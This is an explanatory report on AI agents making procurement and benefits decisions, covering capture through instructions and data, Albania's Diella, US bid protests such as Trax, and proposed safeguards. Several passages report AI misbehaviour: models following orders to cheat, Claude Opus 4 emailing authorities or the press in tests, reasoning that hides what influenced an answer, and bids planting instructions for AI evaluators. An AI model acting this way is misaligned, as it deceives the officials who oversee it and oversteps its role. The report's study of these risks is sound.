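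Rewording an open instruction made much less difference than changing the model. Telling the agents to look at the files and see what needed doing raised the share of runs that produced something only from 17% to 19% among the nine models that Kozachek and Srivastava could compare. Only an explicit task had a large effect. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, but the test gave it no way to ask for one, so some of these agents might do better in an office where they could.

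Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that usually addressed the open issues when the prompt pointed to the files. It contradicted the records in about a third of those runs, while in 47% its text agreed with them throughout. Mistral Small wrote nothing in any of its 60 runs with the same prompt.

A European university used the test to choose an assistant for advising applicants. It counted contradictions of the records as failures, penalised filler, and picked Mistral Small, one of the least productive models. That may be sensible for admissions advice, because an applicant can ask a person if the assistant doesn't answer, but may miss a deadline if it gives the wrong date.

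A benefits office might reasonably choose differently. If the agent reads the flood claimant's letter in a file but ignores it, she goes without money and may never learn why. Acting on the letter may help her, but it may also put a wrong figure in her record. Legislators would normally decide how many wrong payments to risk in order to reach more people in hardship, but here the office's choice of model could largely determine this. Kozachek and Srivastava put the cost of testing one model on one scenario at about $3, so an office can at least check how a model behaves before signing the contract.

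## Who controls the agent: capture through vendors, operators and ministers

Even when an office chooses its model carefully, its agent's behavior also depends on the other people who write its instructions, connect it to files and decide when to run it again. Applicants can try to manipulate the text an agent reads, but someone who captures the agent through the people who build and run it can keep the advantage from one tender to the next.

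### The points of control

Someone who captured the developer that trains the model could influence every customer's decisions, but only crudely, because nobody training a model knows who will bid for a future bridge contract or how much they will bid. The preference would have to be general, such as favoring one company's cloud services. Outside researchers could find a general preference with the paired tests they already run on hiring. They would struggle to find one that appears only when a bid contains a certain phrase, because they would have to guess the phrase.

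The integrator turns the model into a working system and usually builds the search tool that selects documents for the agent. Someone who captures the integrator can target a single firm. If the tool leaves out firm A's maintenance plan, even an unbiased agent will mark A down for not having one. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares such systems to the palace commissioners of Tang dynasty China. These eunuchs began as messengers and gained the power to decide which reports the emperor saw first, so they could steer him without always falsifying anything. Firm A could notice the omission if it received a list of the documents the agent had opened.

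Before every file, an agent receives standing instructions on what to value. Whoever writes them needs no technical skill to favour B and could do it with one reasonable-sounding sentence, such as "treat experience in this region as evidence of reliability". Colleagues might object, and so might rival firms if the city publishes the text.

Someone also supplies the agent's reference data, such as delivery records and typical prices. Whoever controls that data could delete two late deliveries from B's record, or raise the typical price until 110 looks normal. The agent's reasoning would still be sound and its log complete, so an audit of the agent alone would find nothing. The buyers who waited for the late deliveries would know they were missing from the record, but they may never see it.

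Finally, an official may be able to overrule the agent or run it again. Suppose an agent would grant a borderline benefit claim in 60% of runs. An official who can run it up to three times and keep the preferred answer can get an approval 94% of the time if they want one, or a refusal 78% of the time if they want that instead. An override is recorded under the official's name, but the result of a rerun looks like the agent's own decision unless the log includes the discarded runs.

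### From caseworkers to system designers

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis examined agencies that paid student grants and collected traffic fines. Officials there at first judged each file themselves, then worked through screens that guided each decision. Eventually computers made nearly all the routine decisions, and the remaining staff dealt with questions and objections.

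Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion had moved from caseworkers to the designers who turn statutes into code. For example, if students who live away from home get a larger grant, a designer has to decide whether someone who spends every weekend with her parents qualifies. That decision applies to every student, even if no legislator considered it. Their argument covered agencies that make legal decisions in bulk, not work such as teaching or policing.

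In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) makes a similar argument about newer systems. An official who approves a system's output can't answer for objectives and weights that someone else fixed months earlier. Santoro wants elected leaders to authorise those trade-offs before deployment, and suppliers to show how their systems implement them before winning a contract.

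Agents built on language models change the situation described in 2002. They settle many questions only when a file arrives, so some discretion returns to the individual case, but the caseworker doesn't get it back. The designers have looser control than before, but they can still push thousands of judgements in one direction without deciding any of them.

Giving an agent instructions in ordinary language makes capture easier to hide than writing rules in code. A line of code that gives firm B five extra points would incriminate whoever wrote it, but a sentence about regional experience wouldn't. Capture also becomes less reliable, because the author has to test the sentence to know how much it will change the marks, and those tests may leave traces. Auditors also have to run the agent to learn what its instructions do, whereas they could in principle learn what the old code did by reading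 it.

### One instruction, 10,000 decisions

Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions a year, divided equally among 200 officials. Someone who corrupts one official can influence 50 of those decisions. If one AI agent makes all the decisions under the same instructions, someone who alters those instructions can influence all 10,000.

The instruction will change only some of the decisions it reaches. If the sentence about regional experience adds two marks, it makes no difference where the winner already leads by more than two. But if it changes even 3% of the results, whoever captured the agent has altered 300 decisions, six times as many as the corrupt official could alter by cheating in every file.

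The counterargument is that one shared instruction is much easier to inspect than 200 officials' private understandings of what "reliable" means. The office can publish the instruction and keep every version with its date and author. Most of the officials couldn't write down their own understanding if an auditor asked.

An auditor can also experiment on an instruction. If the sentence about regional experience looks suspicious, the auditor can delete it, rerun the year's files and see which decisions change. The agent will change some answers by chance, so the auditor should also run the original instruction twice to see how many. At GPT-5's price for reading a résumé, each run of 10,000 files would cost about $130, though long bids would cost far more.

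The experiment works only if it uses the instruction that was in force at the time. Someone with access could add a sentence on the morning of a tender and delete it that evening. The version history would show this unless the same person could edit the history too. Publishing the instruction also does not protect against a captured model, search tool or delivery record.

The public may not hear about such problems even when officials do. Niu compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable, more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu suspects that these governments resolve failures internally before they become political issues. But the figures would look the same if these governments had fewer failures to begin with, and Niu presents them only as a test of whether the idea is plausible.

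### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, Albania's online portal for government services. According to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026), the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as the world's first AI minister and promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible".

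Diella has no legal standing as a minister, because Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's decree on the new cabinet didn't list Diella. Instead, the decree made Rama, the country's most powerful politician, responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". This gave him direct authority over a system meant to keep politicians out of tenders.

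Diella's known functions are modest. Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT expert, told DW in October 2025 that it was "just a chatbot". In February 2026 he said there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker (Shehu 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). The court case concerns an actor who says the government used her face and voice for the minister without her consent, which the government denies.

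Experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations gave a more favourable assessment in December 2025. Charter97 (2026) reports that they said Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, although they called Albania's overall compliance with EU procurement standards "problematic". It is hard to see how anyone could have measured such an improvement three months after the appointment, when the government hadn't explained Diella's role in tenders.

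That same month, a special anti-corruption court placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect them of belonging to a criminal group that rigged the agency's tenders, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). The group allegedly used threats and violence to make competing firms withdraw their appeals, so that companies chosen in advance could keep the contracts. Rama responded that "we have to wait and see", Koha reports.

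IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports further allegations from an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he dropped appeals against more than a dozen tenders. By August 2026 the director and deputy director faced charges of violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, but prosecutors had not indicted anyone. Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. The investigation was still open in September, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

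If the allegations are true, an honest AI evaluator would have prevented only part of the scheme. It might not have inflated the chosen firms' marks, but it couldn't have protected their rivals from threats, which may deter firms from bidding as well as from appealing.

The case also shows that one agency can hold several points of control. Shehu reports that AKSHI oversees Diella and manages public databases and state IT systems. AKSHI could therefore integrate the system, write its instructions and supply its reference data, and nobody in one of those roles would be independent enough to notice a problem in another.

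Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, argues that an evaluator nobody can audit would help corrupt officials, who could favour a bidder by altering the code or training data. According to Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement*, Rama has responded to fears of manipulation by guaranteeing that Diella will be auditable and traceable at every step. This guarantee would answer much of Kayser-Bril's objection if the auditors were independent of AKSHI and Rama's office.

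In October 2025 Rama set 2026 as the target for an AI procurement system, which he said would be the first in the world (Periskopi, *Rama*, 2025). A year later his economy minister said that procurement would start using AI that autumn (Abc News, *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, 2026). In November, Rama was still describing procurement run entirely by AI as a goal (24 Orë, *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*, 2026).

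Under a new centralised model of procurement presented on 17 November, Diella oversees the process (24 Orë's *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026)). A second assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella (Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026)). The government promises that people will still make the decisions, but in a speech published by the Albanian Government, Rama said that a very high percentage of the work would no longer involve human intervention. Both statements could be true if officials sign whatever the system has prepared.

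Albania is also moving tenders from the ministries to a single purchasing operator, and Rama says ministers no longer have a direct connection with the tenders (Scan TV's *Rama*). Centralizing tenders has the same advantage and danger as a shared instruction. Someone trying to capture the process can no longer profit from an ally in one ministry, but an ally in the central operator would be far more useful. The UN's procurement office has agreed to give the operator six months of technical support, according to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*.

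### Setting a model's leanings by contract

A government can also shape a model openly, through its purchasing terms. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required US agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". Models must answer factual questions truthfully and be ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, proposed an AI contract clause that draws on these principles.

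The order argues that the government should hesitate to regulate private models but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. It mentions an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes. The hiring tests give this argument some support, because several recent models favored some applicants based on race or sex, though no employer had asked for this.

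Suppliers object that they can't promise a model will be neutral. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the GSA received over 75 comments on the clause. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group, wrote that contractors who merely use someone else's model generally can't "guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control, and asked the GSA to withdraw the clause.

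Nvidia warned that the clause would pass obligations down to publishers of open models, which anyone can download. Many of these publishers have no relationship with the government and couldn't comply, so agencies would lose access to their models. Nvidia and its allies have a commercial interest in open models, but the loss would also matter for capture, because outsiders can examine an open model much more thoroughly than a closed one.

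The word "neutral" is the main difficulty. If officials can end a contract because a model isn't neutral, its developer has a reason to find out what those officials consider neutral and train the model to match. The next administration may have a different standard. Still, the GSA published its draft and invited objections, which is far better than a private call from a minister to a developer.

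A contract could instead specify a test. For example, it could require interview rates to stay within half a percentage point of each other across 24,000 pairs of applicants who differ only in name. A supplier could run that test before signing, and a critic could repeat it afterwards.

The neutrality principle also restrains developers more than officials. An agency that wrote a political preference into its own standing instructions could argue that it had complied because the agency, as the user, could see the preference, even though the applicants affected might never see it.

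### Would an agent refuse an improper order?

An agent has no job to lose, but to resist a minister as a protected civil servant can, it would have to recognise that an order is improper, refuse it and keep the refusal from being overridden.

The hardest part for an agent may be recognising that an order is improper. A clerk who reads "treat experience in this region as evidence of reliability" may know that the minister's brother-in-law owns the only firm with such experience. An agent will know this only if it is in the files, and the person giving the order may control the files.

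*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a 2025 *Nature* paper by Nils Köbis and colleagues, provides some experimental evidence on whether agents refuse to cheat. Participants instructed either another person or a language model to report results, such as die rolls, when false reports paid more. The models were far more likely than the human agents to carry out instructions to cheat outright. Explicit prohibitions for the specific task reduced the cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. Those models are now old, and the stakes were small, so today's agents might behave better in a tender. But in a captured office, the person who wants the agent to cheat may also decide whether its instructions prohibit cheating.

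Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes went further than refusing and emailed the authorities or the press in test scenarios where users were committing serious wrongdoing. It did so when it had the necessary tools and its instructions told it to act boldly. A public body couldn't rely on behaviour that depends so much on the wording of its instructions, and an agent that misread a file could accuse an innocent official.

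Even a firm refusal by an agent may not last. An official who turns down a minister remembers the request and can testify about it, but an agent without memory of past sessions doesn't know it has already refused. If an agent refuses 90% of the time and its responses to different wordings are independent, a minister's aide who tries 20 wordings has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. If it refuses 99% of the time, the chance is still 18%. The aide can also replace the model with a more obedient one, which is much quicker than replacing 200 officials whose jobs the law protects.

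Human refusal is unreliable too. Most Robodebt staff kept working, and the Dutch tax authority ignored Palmen's memo. But Palmen still knew what she had written and who had received it, and her superiors couldn't erase her memory the way an operator can erase an AI agent's by starting a new session.

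## Can an AI agent's decision be checked and challenged?

An agent that starts each session afresh keeps no memory of a tender, so anyone checking its work depends on the office's records. American bid protests, in which losing bidders challenge an award before a review body or a court, are a good test of how much reviewers can settle from such records.

### What a log can answer

Suppose firm A has lost to firm B and wants to challenge B's quality mark of 84. An auditor looking into the complaint may want to know four different things:

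| What the auditor wants to know | In firm A's case | Does a log supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| What the system was shown | Whether A's maintenance plan was among the documents | Yes, if the office saves the documents and instructions |
| What it produced | Whether 84 was the first result or the third | Yes, if the office saves every output |
| Why it produced that | Whether B's repair schedule or its confident tone earned the mark | No, only the reasons the model wrote |
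| Whether a person used independent judgement | Whether the evaluator compared the mark with the bid before signing | Only in part |

If a log shows that the evaluator had a 200-page bid open for 40 seconds, that is good evidence that the evaluator didn't check it. A record of 40 minutes would be much weaker evidence that the evaluator did check it, since they may have been away from the screen.

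George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* predicts that losing bidders will ask what role the AI played and whether evaluators validated its findings. It warns that an agency that can't reconstruct an evaluation may struggle to defend the award, even if the evaluation was reasonable.

### Why a model's reasons may not be the real ones

A language model writes its answer a piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text so far. If the office asks for a bid's mark before the reasons, the written reasons can't have produced the mark. They are a plausible account of why a bid like this one might deserve an 84.

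Asking for the reasoning first helps, because the mark then depends partly on what the model has written. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that the design of nearly all leading models forces any long enough series of reasoning steps to pass through the written text. A model doing a long calculation must therefore write down some of its reasoning, although a reader might not understand it. Deciding that a maintenance plan sounds reliable may take far fewer steps, and a model could do that without writing any of them down.

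Researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in about 39%. A familiar company name on a bid could similarly influence an AI evaluator without appearing in its written reasoning.

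Those models are old, but newer ones won't necessarily be easier to check. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says that current models' written reasoning is often meaningfully related to what they are doing but isn't guaranteed to match it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning, partly because better base models can solve more problems without it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

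A court could ask how the developer trained the model. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, argues that judges reviewing regulations written with AI need at least this information to assess whether the model learned from improper factors. It adds that the government's rules for buying commercial products are badly suited to obtaining it.

A reason can be worth checking even if it didn't cause the mark. Suppose the agent writes that B guarantees repairs within 24 hours. Firm A can't tell whether the guarantee earned B its 84, but a judge can open B's bid and see whether the guarantee is there. Reviewers of bid protests spend much of their time on checks like this, which work equally well whether a person or an AI agent wrote the reason.

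### Trax and the unsupported weakness

In 2025 the US Army invited bids for engineering support at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. It chose Southwest Range Services, which already held the contract, over Trax International, whose price was $29.4 million lower. Trax protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the review body that hears most such complaints. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) sets out how the Army had rated the two firms:

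| | Trax | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated price | $420.0 million | $449.4 million |
| Management and staffing | Outstanding (1 significant strength, 2 strengths) | Outstanding (2 significant strengths, 4 strengths) |
| Continuity of operations | Good (2 strengths, 1 weakness) | Outstanding (3 significant strengths) |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
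| Small business participation | Outstanding | Outstanding |

The evaluators assigned Trax one weakness, for planning to reorganise the existing staff by "mirroring" the range's own structure. Trax replied that its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section. The Army conceded that it had assigned the weakness in error, but argued that the error was harmless.

GAO agreed and denied the protest on 14 May 2026. To win, a protester must show that it would have had a substantial chance of the contract without the agency's mistake. The official who made the award had listed the weakness, but when he explained why Southwest was better, he relied on Southwest's strengths and never mentioned the weakness. The weakness also came under the less important of the two technical criteria.

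In late July Trax took the case to the US Court of Federal Claims. According to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award*, Trax alleges in its complaint that the weakness was a "classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the evaluation board had checked. Trax also argues that removing the weakness could have changed the award, with a $29.4 million premium at stake.

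The Army says the official who chose the winner didn't use AI to evaluate proposals. But Trax says the Army "refused to say" whether the evaluation board did, according to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*. That matters because, according to Trax, the official simply adopted the board's findings, including the strengths that won Southwest the contract. The lawsuit still appears to be undecided as of early December 2026.

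The public evidence that AI invented the weakness is thin. GAO's decision doesn't mention AI, and a tired evaluator could have made the same mistake by remembering the word "mirroring" and putting it under the wrong heading. The board's drafts and the outputs of any tool it used could settle the question. Ira Rushing, a lawyer quoted by Federal News Network, thinks Trax may be able to obtain such records if the case survives a motion to dismiss.

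GAO resolved other disputes without needing to know who had written the findings. Trax complained that the evaluators had praised Southwest for planning to keep all the existing staff when its proposal gave a figure of 97%. GAO read the proposal, as anyone with a copy could, and found that Southwest did propose to keep everyone. The 97% was the share of staff it had kept at the start of its previous contract, in December 2019.

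The finding that the error was harmless is harder to verify, because GAO had to infer from the official's written explanation what had influenced him. The record would look the same if the weakness had lowered his opinion of Trax and he had left it out.

A scoring formula would have made it easier to check whether the mistake changed the award. With price weighted at 60% and quality at 40%, Trax's lower price would have been worth 3.9 points, so Southwest would have needed a lead of about ten quality marks to win. If Southwest had led by 12 marks and the false weakness had taken five from Trax, correcting the mistake would have cut the lead to seven and reversed the award, and Trax could have proved this by arithmetic. But the Army compared the bids in words, so nobody can calculate how much the weakness counted against Trax.

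The Court of Federal Claims also considers a protester's chances of winning, though its wording may be slightly easier to satisfy. In an unrelated case, the court ordered the Air Force to redo a price analysis after finding "a greater than an insubstantial chance" that the protester could win, according to Law360's *Air Force Must Redo Price Analysis In Construction Contract*.

Trax has also benefited from GAO's reluctance to second-guess the Army. In February 2026, GAO let Trax keep a $780 million contract at three Army test centres, although Southwest had offered to do the work for $725 million. GAO found that the Army's preference for Trax's management was a reasonable ground for paying more, according to Bloomberg Government's *TRAX Cleared to Perform $780 Million Army Test Center Contract* (2026).

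### Salient's abandoned claim and an output nobody saves

Salient CRGT had already tried to challenge an award by alleging misuse of AI. It wanted to run cloud services for the system that handles federal background checks, and it quoted $550 million against the winner's $472 million. According to GAO's *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026), Salient alleged that the agency had relied on AI instead of its own evaluators. The agency replied that "human evaluators" had assessed the bids. Salient's next filing didn't address this, so in January 2026 GAO treated the claim as abandoned and dismissed it.

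GAO therefore never decided whether an AI evaluation would have been improper. Salient would probably have lost anyway, because even with top ratings it would only have matched the winner on quality, at a much higher price. The agency's reply also left open whether AI played a part, since human evaluators can use an AI summary when they assess a bid.

A bidder who suspects AI was involved usually needs the agency's records to prove it, and some of those records may not exist. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* quotes a solicitation from US Special Operations Command, which warned bidders that it might use AI to summarise their proposals, check compliance and highlight possible strengths, weaknesses and risks. Government staff would make every final judgement, but the tool is "an output-only system", and "Any generated report data is not saved."

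The command may have a good reason for this, since bids contain trade secrets and a tool that stores nothing can't leak them later. But the command has to keep the bids themselves, so storing the tool's reports with them would add little risk. Without those reports, an evaluator could copy a false weakness from the tool into the official findings, and the record would contain only the evaluator's version. A protester in Trax's position could still prove that the weakness was false, but would find it very hard to prove that it came from the tool.

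### What the American rules require

Section 15.308 of the FAR requires the official who selects the winner to use independent judgement and document the reasons. Its long-standing wording also lets that official use reports prepared by others. The Army's statement that its selecting official used no AI therefore addresses the duty of independent judgement fairly directly, but it doesn't cover the board that wrote the report. The rule's drafters presumably assumed that an official with doubts about a report could question the people who wrote it.

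The duty doesn't cover every large purchase either. Salient's half-billion-dollar competition used a simpler procedure for pre-approved suppliers, which requires less documentation.

PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* doubts that a model's reasoning text could count as an agency's documented, independent judgement. It predicts that the first successful protest involving AI will probably succeed because the agency failed to document its decision. That seems plausible, because a protester can show that an explanation is missing without proving that AI was used. Amentum Technology won a 2026 protest against the Defense Intelligence Agency over inadequate documentation and unequal evaluation (SmallGovCon, *GAO Sustains Protest Due to Agency's Inadequate Documentation and Unequal Evaluation*).

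Two 2025 memos from the Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21 and M-25-22, add duties specific to AI. Agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses and identify the "high-impact" ones, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. They must apply minimum risk practices to those uses. According to David Timm's *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, the memos exempt the Defense Department. If so, they didn't apply to the Trax, Salient or Special Operations Command contracts, which were all for defence agencies.

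Timm, a partner at Burr & Forman who represents contractors in bid protests, searched the AI inventories of civilian agencies published in 2026. He found more than 50 uses of generative AI, agents or language processing in procurement or administrative work, only one of which was labeled high-impact. Timm concludes that agencies are avoiding their duties, because he has "no doubt" that using generative AI to evaluate bids is high-impact.

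Timm's count supports a narrower conclusion. Many of the 50 uses may have nothing to do with evaluating bids, and he describes the one labelled use as concerning "claims adjudication and financial decision-making", which doesn't sound like choosing suppliers. The most worrying entry he lists is a health department tool for "co-drafting technical evaluation documents". An agency could still argue that its staff's judgement, rather than the tool's draft, is the principal basis for the award. Whether that is true depends on how carefully staff review the draft, which readers can't tell from the label.

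Timm also relies on M-25-22 for more than it seems to support. The memo is mainly about buying AI, and the passage he quotes requires agencies to test bidders' AI products.

Inspectors have found that agencies label AI uses badly, though their findings are not specific to procurement. In June 2026 the inspector general for the Department of Veterans Affairs criticised leaders for not designating the department's chat tool, VA GPT, as high-impact. The leaders had compared it to a search engine. Timm presents this as part of the same problem, but the report's title shows it was about clinical use. A May report on the Department of Agriculture found weak controls over approved AI and warned that a poor inventory increased the risk of staff using unapproved tools. An evaluator who pastes a bid into such a tool would leave no record in the agency's log.

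Federal News Network reports that in October 2026 industry and legal experts urged the FAR Council to set standards for AI in procurement. Alan Chvotkin, a procurement lawyer, wants agencies to state in solicitations whether and where they will use AI, and to explain how people validated the AI's recommendations. But Timm points out that the GSA's proposed AI clause would make contractors disclose their use of generative AI without requiring the GSA to disclose its own.

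### Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Agencies usually promise that a person will make the final decision. This promise is most useful if that person notices when the AI is wrong, but experiments give mixed evidence about whether people do.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a flight simulator, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it missed that event about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without an aid. Psychologists call this tendency to rely too much on machines "automation bias."

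Officials don't necessarily trust a machine more than a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In one experiment, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants didn't show this pattern, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had recently made them wary.

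These results are compatible because an evaluator may trust an AI summary only as much as a colleague's and still miss what both leave out. The Dutch participants also had the conflicting evidence in front of them, while the students had to look for it.

An evaluator who reads only summaries can check what they include more easily than find what they omit. George Mason University describes an imaginary competition with 20 proposals of several hundred pages each. At 300 pages a proposal and two minutes a page, reading everything would take 200 hours, or five working weeks. Reading two-page summaries would take 80 minutes. If the summary of Trax's proposal cites a page for a plan to mirror the range's structure, the evaluator can check that page in a minute or two. But to discover that the summary omits Trax's best idea, the evaluator has to read all 300 pages.

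More disagreement wouldn't necessarily help, since reviewers can also overrule good advice, as some managers did in the hiring study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li. An agency would need to know how often its reviewers correct real mistakes. It could find out by putting a few false weaknesses into practice files and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### People also make up reasons, but nobody can rerun them

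Defenders of AI evaluators can fairly reply that the reasons people give aren't reliable either. Human evaluators may settle on a rating and justify it afterwards, and they may be sincerely wrong about what persuaded them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. A tester can expose this kind of bias in a language model by changing the order of the options.

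An auditor can rerun a stored model without a particular sentence in its input to test how that sentence affected the decision. This may be better evidence of the sentence's effect than an official's account of what influenced them. An official can still provide useful evidence that rerunning a model can't, such as whether the minister phoned.

If the Army's board did use an AI tool, somebody could test Trax's allegation by giving the same tool the same proposal 50 times. If the mirroring weakness appeared in several runs, that would be strong evidence that the tool had produced it the first time. If it appeared in none, that would be weaker evidence that the tool had not, because a tool that makes the mistake in one run out of 20 has about an 8% chance of not repeating it in 50 runs.

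Reruns could also show whether a mistake was harmless. Suppose an agent had chosen the winner itself, and an auditor found that it picked Trax in 10 runs out of 100 with the false weakness in the file and 40 out of 100 without it. GAO could then measure how the error affected Trax's chances, instead of inferring this from an official's written explanation as it does now. If the figures were 10 and 11, the auditor would have no sign that the error mattered. An auditor couldn't run the same test on an official, who would remember the first decision and have a reputation to protect.

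The auditor would need the same version of the model, the same instructions and the same documents. The supplier may have withdrawn that version by the time a case reaches court, and testing a newer one wouldn't show whether the old one made the mistake. An office that discards outputs, as the Special Operations Command plans to, might still be able to rerun its tool, but it couldn't show which of the possible outputs its evaluators had read.

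Reruns would also cover only part of a decision like the Army's. An auditor could find out how often a tool produces a false weakness, but not how the official would have compared the two firms without seeing the false weakness. Having a person make the final decision gives a court somebody to question, but also means that nobody can rerun the whole decision.

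## Safeguards and the protection each one preserves

An auditor can rerun an agent only if the office kept the documents and instructions the agent used, and the rerun helps a losing bidder only if somebody has the power to reverse the award. Many safeguards depend on earlier ones, so an office has to start setting them up well before the first bid arrives.

### Before the bids arrive

If a public body publishes its criteria and their weights before anyone bids, an evaluator who favours firm B can't later give local experience more weight because B has plenty of it. Publishing takes little effort, but it stops the body from rewarding a good idea that its criteria didn't foresee. EU procurement law already requires published criteria and usually weights. But in the *Dimarso* case (2016), the EU's Court of Justice let authorities keep their detailed marking method private, as long as it doesn't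 alter the criteria or weights. An AI evaluator's instructions would probably count as part of that method, so a city could announce that quality carries 40% of the weight without revealing what it told the AI about local experience.

An office can also let the agent find facts and leave the decision to a fixed rule. In the Robodebt example, an agent could read the woman's payslips, record her earnings for each fortnight and cite the page for each figure. Fixed code would then calculate her benefit. Anyone with the file could check both steps, and no official would have discretion to use in exchange for a bribe. The rule would still make no exceptions, so a claimant just over the income limit would get nothing even if a flood had destroyed her home.

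This arrangement fails when the agent records the wrong facts, as the municipal assistants sometimes did even with honest files. An official should therefore check any figure that decides a claim against the cited page. Some questions that look factual also require judgement, such as whether a brother who has just moved in belongs to the household.

If an office wants to keep some judgement, it can cap the share of the score that depends on it. Suppose firms A and B both deserve a quality mark of 70, A bids 100, and a corrupt or manipulated evaluator gives B a perfect 100. B can then draw level with A at a price of:

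100 / (1 − 0.3 × judged weight / price weight)

With price weighted at 90% and judged quality at 10%, B can charge up to 103.4. That limit rises to 108.1 at 80/20 and 125 at 60/40.

The city can keep a low cap on judged points and still give quality a high weight. It could give 60 points for price, 25 for promises that anyone can check, such as a repair crew on site within 24 hours, and 15 for judged quality. A false perfect mark for judged quality would then add only 4.5 points to B's score, less than the roughly 5.5 points B loses by bidding 110. But if B's checkable promises really deserve a 95 against A's 70, B gains 6.25 points and wins, whereas a firm that had earned a 95 lost under the 90/10 formula.

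The cap makes choosing the promises more valuable to a corrupt official, who may know that B already keeps a crew nearby. Bidders may also promise more than they intend to deliver, so the contract needs penalties large enough to make breaking a promise unprofitable.

Removing names before evaluation hides which applicant is somebody's friend and prevents a model from reacting to the race or sex a name suggests. But *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports an experiment with France's public employment service in which participating firms became less likely to interview minority applicants when they received anonymous résumés. The firms had volunteered, and some had probably been making allowances for minority applicants, which anonymity prevented.

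Bids are harder to anonymise than résumés, because a firm that says it has maintained the city's bridges since 2012 has identified itself. Hiding identities would also hide the delivery records that Kelman wanted buyers to use. A city can still use those records by having the agent mark each plan without the firm's name, then having fixed code add points for past performance.

The office can expose hidden text by turning each page into an image, extracting the text from the image and comparing it with the text in the original file. The agent reads only what a person would see. An official should review any difference before accusing anyone, because some hidden text is innocent, such as picture descriptions for blind readers. Conversion can also garble tables. It doesn't protect against persuasive wording or visible instructions, which worked more often than hidden ones in the municipal tests.

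An office can test a polished bid by questioning the people who submitted it. The US Department of Commerce's *Framework for AI Reporting (FAIR)*, an informal guide from the department's procurement lab, suggests doing this through oral presentations and phone interviews. It also offers a clause requiring bidders to disclose which AI tools they used and how. Disclosure depends on the bidders' honesty, and using AI doesn't make a bid bad. Interviews are more informative, but they put an official back in a private conversation with a bidder, so the office should record them.

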